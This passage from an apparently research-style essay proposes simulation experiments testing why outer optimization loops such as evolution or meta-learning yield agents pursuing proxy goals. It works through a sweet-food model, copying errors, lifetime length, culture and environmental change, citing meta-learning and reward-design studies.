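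Gradient descent does not choose among finished specifications, so this limit does not apply to it. But even when a step adjusts a billion weights, the size of the update is not the amount of information it carries about the intended goal. If the best food is sweet in every training example, a billion nudges give the network no reason to prefer nourishment to sweetness. The same is true of selection. Experiments on bandwidth therefore need a world in which the two goals sometimes call for different choices. (An outer loop can use gradients too, called meta-gradients, but switching to them changes more than the bandwidth.)

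### What copying errors do to a longer reward

A specification also loses information through copying errors. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, illustrates this with a geneticist in prison who breeds fruit flies to send a message. She releases the last generation, and a friend outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The length of the longest message she can reliably send measures how much information selection can keep in a genome.

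If each of $L$ bits miscopies with probability $u$, a copy is perfect with probability about $e^{-Lu}$. A breeder who keeps the best half of the flies can hold the message steady only if at least half of the copies are perfect, so $L$ can't exceed about $0.69/u$. At an error rate of 1 percent, that is 69 bits. With sex and very long genomes, Watkins finds that the limit grows with $1/u^2$ instead, and his formula gives about 1,100 bits at the same error rate. In an addendum to his post, Yudkowsky reports that his own simulation of sexual reproduction did not match his original result, and that Wei Dai's rewrite of the program also gave a limit that grew with $1/u^2$.

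The rewards in the sweet-food model are far shorter than 69 bits, but copying errors still matter there because the two rewards compete. Suppose the sweetness reward takes 1 bit and the nourishment reward takes 10, each bit has a 1 percent chance of being miscopied, and any line that inherits a miscopied reward dies out. Then 99 percent of sweetness rewards are copied intact, compared with $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4 percent, of nourishment rewards. To persist alongside the sweetness-seekers, the nourishment-seekers need $0.99/0.904$ times as many offspring, or about 9.5 percent more.

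Without copying errors, the two rewards tie in the ancestral environment if agents learn from both equally fast. With copying errors, the sweetness reward reliably wins. If the two start out equally common, there are about 92 sweetness-seekers for every nourishment-seeker after 50 generations. In the earlier calculation, the nourishment-seekers learned more slowly and got 82.0 nourishing meals to the sweetness-seekers' 89.2. With copying errors, they would need 97.6 to keep up, which is impossible because even the best food nourishes only 90 percent of the time.

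The extra offspring that the nourishment reward needs depends on both its length and the error rate:

| Chance of miscopying each bit | 10-bit nourishment reward | 100-bit nourishment reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% more | 10.4% more |
| 1% | 9.5% more | 170% more |
| 5% | 59% more | about 160 times as many |

The nourishment reward can overcome this handicap if enough agents spend their whole lives in the changed environment, where plain food is better. Without copying errors, it wins once about 17 percent of lives are like this. With a 1 percent error rate, it needs about 32 percent. An outer loop that copies reliably can therefore keep the nourishment reward in worlds where one that makes more errors loses it.

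Lengthening the specification from 10 bits to 100 at a 1 percent error rate per bit lets it hold more information, but also produces ten times as many copying mistakes on average. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can also run a 100-bit version with a 0.1 percent error rate, which keeps the average number of mistakes per copy the same as in the 10-bit version.

### An attempt to squeeze the specification

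Some researchers expect a small inherited specification to be an advantage, because it leaves no room for rules that work in only one setting. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, tested this idea on networks that start each life with random weights. Each network inherits a set of learning rules, each made of five numbers, which adjust the connection between two neurons according to how active both are. Earlier work gave every connection its own rule. Palm and colleagues made many connections share a rule, and used the outer loop to find both the rules and which connection used which.

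They tried the networks on car racing and on a simulated four-legged walker, intending to train on four versions of each task and test on a fifth. With one rule per connection, the walker scored an average of 928 on its standard body. With shared rules, it scored about zero at every level of sharing they tried. A different optimization method later raised this to 555, which was still much worse. Sharing rules also failed in car racing.

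The small specifications in these results may have performed poorly because the search failed to find good ones. Palm and colleagues give this explanation, arguing that it is hard to improve a rule before knowing which connections will use it, and hard to assign connections to rules that are still bad. In parallel work, Pedersen and Risi started with a separate rule for every connection, then repeatedly merged similar rules and retrained. They ended up with far fewer rules and better performance in unfamiliar settings. An experimenter who gets poor results from a small specification should check whether a good one of that size exists, for example by compressing a larger one that works.

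Palm and colleagues also limited the number of rules rather than the number of bits, as they point out. With 12,800 connections and a rule for each, the outer loop has 64,000 numbers to tune. If those connections share 100 rules, it has only 500 numbers for the rules but 1.28 million for the assignments. By that count, their bottleneck increased the total instead of reducing it. They measured how far the agents traveled, not what the agents were pursuing, so the result doesn't favor any reading of the evolution argument.

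### Can an inherited reward refer to a learned concept?

Even a large specification might be unable to refer to the right thing. Alex Turner, who developed a theory of human values with Pope, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly attach a reward or a fear to an idea that the brain learns later. Nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent a concept like death, so genes can't target them. Similarly, researchers can't tell before training where a neural network will store its concept of a tree.

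Sensory signals are different because they enter the brain at predictable places, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and connect it to reward. Turner doubts that learned concepts also settle in roughly the same place in everyone. People born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. He put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events of this kind at 4 percent, raised it to 8 after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3.

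His readers raised several objections:

- Animals regulated hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. One reader thinks evolution connected the newer learning brain to these older circuits through signals from the body, so that ideas about food or threats become tied to them automatically. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it reaches abstract concepts.
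- A crude inborn detector could teach a better learned one. A chick follows whatever large thing moves nearby soon after it hatches, usually its mother, and learns to recognize her in particular. Sometimes it attaches itself to a human instead, which is the error this account predicts. Turner replied that the chick relies on direct sensory signals, so nothing inaccessible is involved.
- The genome could store a few rough examples of a tree and, once the brain has developed, find the neurons that respond to them most strongly. Turner accepts that this is possible in theory but thinks such schemes rarely work in practice.

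A simulation could test these ideas with three groups of agents. Agents in the first group have a fitness sensor (the offspring gauge proposed earlier) connected to a fixed input, and their inherited reward can include a weight for that input. Agents in the second group have no fitness sensor and learn to predict offspring from smell, appearance and the state of their bodies, but their inherited reward can refer only to their senses. The third group is like the second, except that each newborn also inherits a few examples of good foods and a rule that attaches reward to whichever learned unit responds most to those examples.

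If Turner is right, only the agents with the sensor should come to pursue offspring reliably. If the third group does too, the objection about stored examples is right, at least for small networks. The experimenter also needs to check that the agents in the second and third groups learned to predict offspring. Otherwise, a failure to pursue offspring might mean that they lacked the concept, not that their reward couldn't be based on it.

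A ready-made sensor might also shorten the reward, to 1 bit if pointing to the sensor is as simple as pointing to sweetness. In the sweet-food model, this would cut the nourishment reward from 10 bits to 1 and remove its 9.5 percent handicap. To find out whether the sensor helped by supplying a concept or by shortening the reward, the experimenter can pad the sensor reward with extra bits that also have to be copied correctly.

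### Widening what reaches the learner

The third kind of bandwidth concerns the agent's own lifetime. *Breaching the Bottleneck* started with agents that learned from reward, a single number, and let evolution add circuits that changed the network's connections using other information. In each life, an agent made 50 attempts to reach a target on a flat surface, with ten steps per attempt. It saw the target's position rotated by an angle that changed between lives, so it had to learn how its movements related to what it saw. Evolution ran for 1,500 generations.

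Ordinary reward learning took more than 3,000 attempts to master the task. The evolved agents mastered it in about 10, and by the end of the run they no longer learned from reward. In a control version, the new circuits could take only a single number as input. Those agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 after 50 attempts, compared with about 0.7 for agents that evolved with reward learning alone. Agents with the full set of signals scored above 0.9 after five attempts. Evolution made no progress when it had to build the new circuits without reward learning to start from.

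The comparison is good evidence that channel width affects learning speed. It is weaker evidence about bandwidth between generations, because half of the mutations to the network's weights were guided rather than random. These moved a child toward what its parent had learned, or trained its circuits to reproduce the parent's learning. The parent pool held 25 of every 100 agents, so selection alone could have added only about 2 bits per generation. The guided mutations added more, but the study did not measure how much.

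The most important result for a study of goals is that the agents stopped using reward. If the experimenter reversed the reward, so that agents earned it by moving away from the target, these agents would still learn to approach the target, because evolution had built it into the way they learned. Letting evolution pass on more can thus make a goal harder to change within a lifetime, whether or not it is the right goal.

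### If the mismatch shrinks, and if it stays

In a world where sweetness and nourishment don't always go together, agents might pursue fitness more often as the specification grows from a short reward to a complete policy. That result would support the level reading and weaken the default reading. If a longer specification makes no difference but a fitness sensor helps, and padding the sensor reward doesn't cancel the benefit, the results would support the missing-concept reading instead.

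If mismatches shrink only when selection adds more bits per generation, the result favors Simplicia's point about how much more feedback developers can give.

If mismatches stay common at every size and every rate, that is evidence for the default reading and against the level reading. But the experimenter first has to rule out a failed search like the one Palm and colleagues had. One way is to put a hand-written fitness-seeking specification in the starting population and see whether the outer loop keeps it.

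## Vary how long each agent learns

Pope strongly emphasizes how long the inner loop runs before the outer loop acts again. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers a conservative rate, and that a generation lasts 20 years. A brain would then make about 1.2 billion updates before selection makes one slight change to the mix of genes. The rate is a guess, but even at one update a minute, a brain would make more than 10 million.

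Pope blames the human mismatch partly on this ratio of learning steps to outer-loop steps, since selection can't correct a habit during a person's lifetime, whereas gradient descent corrects a network after every batch of examples. If mismatches are just as common when the outer loop acts after every few learning steps, this explanation fails.

### The evidence from meta-learning

Pope adds that AI developers have no reason to copy the human ratio, because it wastes computing power. His evidence is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed this method for teaching networks new tasks from a few examples. The outer loop stores one set of starting weights. For each task, an inner loop copies those weights and improves the copy with a few steps of gradient descent. The outer loop then adjusts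 the starting weights so that future copies do better after the same number of steps.

According to Pope, MAML spent 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that compute, or even the whole inner loop. The settings that Finn and colleagues report do contain numbers in this range, but they are counts of steps:

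| Task | Steps per learner | Learners per outer update | Inner steps per outer update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, 5 to choose from | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Handwritten characters, 20 to choose from | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Photographs, 1 example per category | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Photographs, 5 examples per category | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Moving to a point on a plane | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated running | 1 | 40 | 40 |

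Each learner took between one and five steps. The larger totals add up the steps of all the learners in one outer update, whereas Pope's 1.2 billion is for a single brain. Counted per learner, MAML's ratio is at most 5 to 1. Step counts are also a poor guide to compute, because each outer update has to work backward through the learners' steps, which takes a lot of computation.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) removed most of the inner loop's updates by letting it adjust only the network's last layer. On the photographs with five examples per category, accuracy fell only from 63.1 to 61.5 percent. Training ran about 1.7 times as fast, so the removed updates had taken roughly two fifths of the training time. If the inner loop had used 10 times as much compute as everything else, training should have sped up far more.

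They could also drop the inner loop after training and classify each new photograph by its similarity to the examples, which gave 62.2 percent accuracy. When they left out the inner loop during training, accuracy was only 43.0 percent, about the same as with an untrained network.

Pope is therefore right that nearly all the useful learning in these tests happened in the outer loop, but he overstates how much of the inner loop can be removed. The tests are also weak evidence about agents that learn over long lives, because a MAML learner inherits a complete set of tuned weights and learns for five steps, while a human inherits a small genome and learns for decades.

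### Long chains of reasoning

A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether newer AI systems had weakened his case. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, often rewarding correct answers. The commenter thought that extremely long chains on hard problems pretty much meet Pope's conditions for a failure like the human one.

The model's weights stay fixed during a chain of thought, but the model can try an approach, find that it fails and use that result later, which is a kind of learning within a lifetime. If a chain runs to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and gets one score at the end, the model takes 100,000 steps per score. That is 12,000 times fewer than Pope's figure for a brain, but 20,000 times more than the five steps a MAML learner takes.

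A reply to the comment named two remaining differences. Training can adjust a model according to what a chain contained, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genome. A model also starts each chain with what it has already learned about human values. The same person expected developers to give up the first advantage eventually, since human language is probably not the best medium for every problem.

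Long chains of thought narrow the gap in lifetime length but not the gap in bandwidth. Longer training runs add outer steps along with inner ones, so they don't change the ratio of inner to outer steps. They do change it if we count a whole run as one lifetime and treat the developers, who choose the reward and the learning algorithm, as the outer loop. A simulation can reproduce a reasoning model's situation with agents that inherit all their weights, keep them fixed and learn only through a memory.

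### When a proxy is the best reward

Singh and colleagues' formula implies that a proxy can be the best reward for a limited learner. They tested this by trying thousands of reward functions.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives in a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always holds food. The agent has to open the box and eat on the next step, or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes.

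In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward in each version encouraged agents to open boxes as well as to eat. In the version with empty boxes, the best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes for 10,000 steps and were ready when the food arrived. They also ran back and forth to eat from both boxes, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly loitered near one. Under some other rewards, agents opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

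Singh and colleagues found a similar balance in their earlier study, where thirsty agents could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and the best penalty was just 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too little.

The largest gap appeared in a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches it, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent plans ahead using a model of the world that it learns, but the model wrongly assumes that the current view contains everything relevant. It therefore expects worms where it found them before. The reward has two parts:

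$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after the agent eats and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The fitness-based reward has $\beta_F = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$. In the best reward, $\beta_F$ was 0.147 and $\beta_c$ was 0.989, so the weight on novelty was nearly seven times the weight on eating.

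Singh and colleagues expect the fitness-based reward to be good enough if the world is stable, lives are long enough and the learning method eventually finds the best policy. They did not vary lifetime alone to check this. However, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same worm world for 200,000 steps. Converting their rates into totals gives this comparison:

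| Agent | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 1.09 | about 1.7 |
| Random actions | 60.5 | about 1,200 |
| Best reward | 408.7 | about 14,900 |
| Agent that keeps track of where it has looked | not tested | about 23,100 |

Even with twenty times as long to learn, the agent with the fitness-based reward found fewer than two worms, because more time doesn't help a learner whose problem is a bad model of the world.

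Sorg and colleagues also let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Agents that couldn't plan at all acted randomly whatever their reward. For agents that could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no proxy improved on the fitness-based reward. For agents in between, a proxy helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

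Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a proxy. If they are right, a perfect outer loop gives proxies to weak learners, but strong learners gain nothing from them. Proxies that appear only among weak learners would then be poor evidence for the default reading. They could still cause problems if agents became more capable after the outer loop had stopped, because the agents would keep a reward that made up for a weakness they no longer had.

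### Lives too short for learning

Before comparing lifetimes, an experimenter should check that the agents learn at all. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied when an outer loop produces learners and when it produces agents with fixed habits. In their simplest world, an agent chooses between two levers. One always pays 0. The average payment from the other, $\mu$, differs from life to life and follows a bell curve centered on −1. Individual payments vary around $\mu$. An agent that lives for $T$ pulls should try the uncertain lever some number of times and then stay with whichever lever looks better. The best number of tries is

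$$n^* = \arg\max_n \Big[-n + (T-n)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \; p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]\Big]$$

Each try reduces the agent's reward by 1 on average. The agent then uses its remaining $T - n$ pulls on the uncertain lever if its estimate $\hat\mu$ is positive.

Suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and individual payments don't vary, so a single try reveals $\mu$. The uncertain lever is better in about 16 percent of lives, and knowing $\mu$ raises the average payment by about 0.083 per pull. Trying the lever loses 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only if more than 12 pulls remain. An agent that lives for 10 pulls should therefore never try the uncertain lever, while one that lives for 100 always should.

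Lange and Sprekeler trained networks that keep their weights fixed during a life and learn through their memory, much as a reasoning model does. Some networks learned to explore and others always pulled the safe lever. The boundary between these outcomes was sharp and shifted as lives grew longer, as the formula predicts. Near the boundary, they trained 1,000 networks from different random starts. Some never tried the uncertain lever while others explored and learned, so an average over the runs would describe neither group.

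They also built a maze with a small reward in a fixed place, a medium one in any of 5 places and a large one in any of 11. Agents with short training lives walked straight to the small reward. Those with longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Agents did worse when they had more or less time than in training, so giving trained agents extra time is no substitute for evolving long-lived ones.

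Fixed habits make goals harder to measure. A short-lived agent that ignores the better lever may look indifferent to reward, even though ignoring it is the best policy across all lives. The experimenter can check for fixed habits by putting copies of an agent in worlds where different levers are rewarded and seeing whether their behavior comes to differ. Lange and Sprekeler's outer loop was gradient descent on a complete set of weights, so selection on a short specification may put the boundary between fixed habits and learning elsewhere.

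### Sweet food over longer lives

Agents in the sweet-food model always learn, but the relative advantage of a quickly learned reward depends on how long they live. In the ancestral environment, agents that live for $T$ meals get $0.9T - 0.8$ nourishing meals with the sweetness reward and $0.9T - 8$ with the nourishment reward. The difference is 7.2 meals however long they live, because both kinds of agent eat the sweet food once they have learned.

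| Meals per life | Fitness, sweetness reward | Fitness, nourishment reward | Lead as a share of sweetness fitness | Generations to go from equal numbers to 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.2 | 37.0 | 16% | 26 |
| 100 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 8.1% | 55 |
| 500 | 449.2 | 442.0 | 1.6% | 285 |
| 5,000 | 4,499.2 | 4,492.0 | 0.16% | about 2,900 |

Longer lives weaken selection against the faithful reward but never favor it, so in a small population with long lives, chance largely decides which reward takes over. With 100 agents, half of each kind, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the sweetness reward a better than 99.9 percent chance of taking over when lives last 100 meals, but only about 54 percent when they last 5,000. An experimenter who saw the faithful reward often take over in the longer runs could easily mistake this for evidence that long lives make selection favor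 it.

Longer lives don't reduce the handicap from copying errors. At the 1 percent error rate used earlier, agents with the 10-bit nourishment reward still need about 9.5 percent more offspring than agents with the sweetness reward to keep up, so the sweetness reward would win easily even with lives of 5,000 meals.

Long lives do favor the faithful reward if the proxy doesn't lead agents to the best food. Suppose there is also a savory food that always nourishes. Agents with the sweetness reward taste each food once, using 3 meals, and agents with the nourishment reward taste each ten times, using 30. Over a life of $T$ meals, their fitness is $0.9T - 0.7$ and $T - 10$ respectively, so the nourishment reward wins in any life longer than 93 meals. Under the level reading, mismatches should become more common as lives lengthen, but in this stable world they would become less common. An experimenter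 should test lifetimes both in worlds where the proxy leads agents to the best food and in worlds where it doesn't.

Longer lives also leave fewer generations for the same amount of computing. With 1,000 agents and a billion learning steps in total, lives of 100 steps allow 10,000 generations, but lives of 10,000 steps allow only 100. At 3 bits per generation, selection could add at most 30,000 bits in the first case and 300 in the second. The experimenter should therefore compare lifetimes twice, once with equal numbers of generations and once with equal total steps.

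### Agents that teach their successors

In all these set-ups, an agent's knowledge is lost when it dies. Pope thinks the same was true of animals before humans, and that human abilities rose so suddenly because culture let some learning survive. He estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived. For this estimate, he counts one brain update as equal to one step of selection.

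Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers this history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals could already pass on more than genes, through imitation, chemical signals before birth and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in some brain areas, which suggests that imitation can pass on a lot of information. Since passing on learning is so useful, he would be surprised if evolution had not already made use of it.

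He suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread and compete. He imagines a world where repeating one exact string of 128 bits lets an ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Ancestors might have been easily able to pass on 128 bits but lacked the right string. One reader replied that animals' ways of passing on behavior are far weaker than speech, since a monkey that copies a movement doesn't learn why it works. On this view, Pope needs to claim only that earlier species couldn't keep improving on what they passed on.

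An extra arm of the experiment could let newborns learn by watching elders. Before eating its own first meal, each newborn watches some of an elder's meals and sees which ones nourished the elder. In the original two-food model, a nourishment-seeker spends 20 meals learning. Each of those meals that watching replaces cuts the sweetness-seekers' lead by 0.4, so replacing 18 erases it. Another group should see only what the elder chose, because copying a choice may pass on a habit without the reason for it. A control group should watch meals with shuffled outcomes.

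To compare Pope's and Kulveit's accounts, the simulated world also needs knowledge that builds up, such as recipes that depend on earlier recipes. Suppose each generation discovers 10 recipes and passes on a fraction $r$ of all it knows. The total levels off at $10/(1-r)$, or 20 recipes if half survive, 100 if 90 percent do and 1,000 if 99 percent do. Pope's account fits better if ability takes off at about the same channel width in every run. Kulveit's fits better if runs with equally wide channels take off at very different times, or never, because agents first have to find the right recipe by chance.

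The teaching arm can also help test whether culture makes agents' goals diverge from fitness. Kulveit thinks evolution kept the brains of every species except humans mostly aligned with fitness, which makes culture a possible cause of the human mismatch. The experimenter can give long-lived agents the same inherited reward, let only some of them teach, and run the choice tests on both groups. If mismatches are rare until agents can teach, culture is a better explanation than long learning. If they are already common among agents that never teach, culture may not have been necessary for the human mismatch.

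## Change the environment between generations

In most of the calculations so far, agents lived in the same kind of world that had shaped their inherited reward. In humans, the mismatch became obvious only when the world changed. How an agent copes with a change depends on whether it has already finished learning.

### Frozen agents and fresh learners

The frozen test stops an adult's learning before the world changes, so it tests the policy the adult has already learned. In the fresh-learner test, a newborn does all its learning in the changed world, which tests what the outer loop passed on.

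As Pope argues, modern people resemble fresh learners. An AI model released with fixed weights is closer to a frozen adult, so anyone who cites human history as a warning about released models is using the result of the fresh-learner test to predict the result of the frozen-adult test.

The sweet-food model shows how much the two results can differ. After the environment changes, sweet food nourishes 30 percent of the time and plain food 70 percent.

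| Inherited reward | Food an adult learned to eat in the ancestral world | Nourishing share of meals, frozen adult | Nourishing share of meals, newborn that has finished learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Sweet | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nourishment | Sweet | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the ancestral world, sweet food was the best choice under either reward, so both kinds of adult formed the same habit and now fail in the same way. An experimenter who ran only frozen tests couldn't tell which agents had inherited the faithful reward.

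The frozen agents keep eating sweet food as its value drops from 0.9 to 0.3, so they fit the change reading whichever reward they inherited. The default reading is about what the outer loop usually produces. In this model the outer loop produces a reward, so the fresh-learner test is the relevant one, and the default reading gains support only if newborns in most runs learn to eat the wrong food. The frozen test is relevant when the outer loop sets the whole policy, as gradient descent does for a neural network.

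The newborn with the sweetness reward learns correctly, and the error is in the reward it inherited. So it can be true both that ice cream lovers learned exactly what their reward circuits reinforced and that nothing in the ancestral world favored a better reward.

"Frozen" also needs a definition for agents that learn through memory, as reasoning models do. A sweet-food agent with fixed weights could still follow the rule "try each food ten times, then eat whichever nourished you more", and it would do as well in a changed world as a fresh learner with the nourishment reward. The experimenter should run the frozen test twice, once with the agent's memory working and once with it wiped before every meal.

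Some existing systems already have part of the setup this requires. Bolouri and colleagues train a newly initialized policy on each new reward function and keep the surviving policies fixed in later generations, but their environment never changes.

### How common the change has to be

So far the change has come as a complete surprise. Suppose instead that a share $q$ of each generation spends its whole life with the changed foods, while the outer loop is still selecting. In an ancestral life of $T$ meals, the nourishment reward costs an agent 7.2 nourishing meals compared with the sweetness reward, because it takes longer to learn from. In a changed life it gains the agent $0.4T - 4.4$ meals. The nourishment reward therefore wins if

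$$q > \frac{7.2}{0.4T + 2.8}$$

The threshold is about 32 percent with 50 meals per life and 0.36 percent with 5,000. It falls because a long-lived agent loses the same 7.2 meals as a short-lived one in the ancestral world, but loses nearly 2,000 in the changed world if it has the wrong reward.

Copying errors remove much of this advantage. In the earlier calculation, with a 1 percent error rate per bit, agents with the longer nourishment reward needed 9.5 percent more offspring to keep up. That handicap doesn't shrink as lives get longer, so the threshold at 5,000 meals rises from 0.36 percent to about 19 percent, and even endless lives would not lower it much.

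Selection also works slowly near a threshold. If 1 percent of lives are changed, agents eat 5,000 meals and there are no copying errors, the nourishment reward has an advantage of about 0.3 percent per generation. Starting from equal numbers, it would take about 1,600 generations to outnumber the sweetness reward 100 to 1. After 50 generations the ratio would be only about 1.15 to 1, so an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that selection favored neither reward.

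Below the threshold, the sweetness reward is the best one for the mix of lives that agents actually live, so even an ideal outer loop would select it. Frequent mismatches there mostly reflect the experimenter's choice of $q$ and $T$. If mismatches stay common well above the threshold, the outer loop is failing to find a better reward, which is much stronger evidence for the default reading. The experimenter should therefore run many values of $q$ and compare the threshold with the value at which the faithful reward actually replaces the sweetness reward.

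### When whole generations change together

A drought or a new technology usually affects everyone at once. In that case, averaging offspring over good and bad generations gives the wrong answer, as Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, explain. If each member of a type leaves $W_u$ offspring in generation $u$, its numbers multiply from one generation to the next. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the growth rate over $t$ generations is

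$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{N_t}{N_0} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=0}^{t-1}\ln W_u$$

Over many generations with independent environmental changes, a type's average logarithmic growth rate approaches the average of $\ln W$, where $W$ is its number of offspring per individual in a generation. The type with the highest average $\ln W$ eventually dominates, even if another type has more offspring on average.

Suppose each life has 50 meals and one generation in four is changed. Sweetness-seekers get 44.2 nourishing meals in an ordinary generation and 15.4 in a changed one, for an average of 37.0. Nourishment-seekers get 37.0 and 31.0, for an average of 35.5. Despite their higher average, sweetness-seekers decline relative to nourishment-seekers. Their relative numbers grow by a factor of about 1.70 over three ordinary generations, then fall by a factor of 2.01 in the changed one, for a loss of about 15 percent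 every four generations.

The threshold is the value of $q$ at which the two types grow equally fast:

$$(1-q)\ln\frac{44.2}{37.0} = q\ln\frac{31.0}{15.4}$$

This gives about 20 percent, compared with 32 percent when the change affects individuals separately. The same calculations for other lifetimes give these thresholds:

| Meals per life | Separate lives change | Separate lives, with copying errors | Whole generations change | Whole generations, with copying errors |
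|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 45% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 | 17% | 32% | 10% | 20% |
| 500 | 3.6% | 22% | 1.9% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 0.36% | 19% | 0.19% | 11% |

The last two columns hold only for large populations over many generations. Autzen and Okasha note that in a small population, the chance that a rare type takes over can be a better guide than its long-run growth. They also cite an example in which the type that must eventually win spends a long time with a good chance of being almost extinct. A simulated population of 100 could permanently lose the nourishment reward during a long run of ordinary generations. Survival also needs to be measured separately, because *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that the strategy with the best long-run growth is not always the most likely to survive.

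Evolution may not choose a single reward. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* discusses bet-hedging, in which a type gives up some average fitness for better long-run growth. A parent could hedge by giving some children the sweetness reward and others the nourishment reward. With lives of 50 meals and a changed environment in one generation in five, the best mix gives the nourishment reward to about 44 percent of children. This mix grows as fast as a type that gets 36.3 nourishing meals per life in every generation, compared with 35.8 for pure sweetness-seekers and 35.7 for pure nourishment-seekers. More than half the agents would then have a mismatch, even though the outer loop had done as well as possible in these conditions.

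### An outer loop that looks for rare cases

An experimenter can search for the environments in which agents do worst, instead of waiting for the environment to change as happens in nature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study minimax-regret training, which judges a policy by its *regret*, meaning how far its score falls short of the best possible score in a given maze. This training looks for the policy whose largest regret, over any mix of mazes, is as small as possible, whereas ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix.

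Their first theorem shows how badly a policy that pursues the proxy can do after training if distinguishing mazes were too rare in training to eliminate it. Suppose 90 percent of the mazes it later meets are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.5 of a possible score of 1 in each. The theorem then allows a trained policy to fall more than 0.45 short on average.

Their second theorem rules this out for minimax-regret training. A policy that can see the whole maze can in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore in any mix of mazes it meets later.

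In the sweet-food model with lives of 100 meals, a reward's regret is how far it falls short of the better of the two rewards. The sweetness reward has a regret of 0 meals in the ancestral world and 35.6 in the changed one, while the nourishment reward has a regret of 7.2 in the ancestral world and 0 in the changed one. An outer loop that minimized the worst regret would choose nourishment even if only one life in a million met the changed foods, whereas ordinary selection would favor it only if more than about 17 percent of lives did.

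The guarantee depends on being able to create the changed environment and score agents correctly in it. Selection could not act on how ancestral humans would respond to contraception. Developers can test many more situations in advance than evolution could, but they must still be able to produce the one that matters.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions. One stores the mazes in which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score and trains on them. The other does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored mazes. In the game where cheese usually lies in a corner, every regret-based method worked when 1 percent of the mazes were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. The editing method, combined with a program that calculated the best possible score in each maze, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share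 of distinguishing mazes they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

Without that program, the methods estimate the best possible score from the agent's best past attempt. This estimate worked badly in the keys and chests game. Agents rarely scored well by luck in mazes with few chests, so their estimated regret there was small, and the method rarely selected those mazes even though the agents needed them for training. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

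These experiments all froze the agents' weights during testing, and gradient descent had set those weights directly. The results weaken the default reading's claim that mismatches appear whatever the optimizer, because choosing the mazes differently often removed the mismatch with the same network and reward. They support the change reading for ordinary training, where a goal that looked right in common mazes failed in rare ones.

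### Training on one goal and then another

Companies usually train a model in several stages with different objectives, so at a later stage the model is still learning, but not from scratch. Brown and Young (2026) built a small version of this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then trained for the same length of time on a second object. Afterward, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes containing two objects and counted how often it reached each one first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

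The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the favorite in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. After training on the second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even those the second stage never rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned to value the new feature much less.

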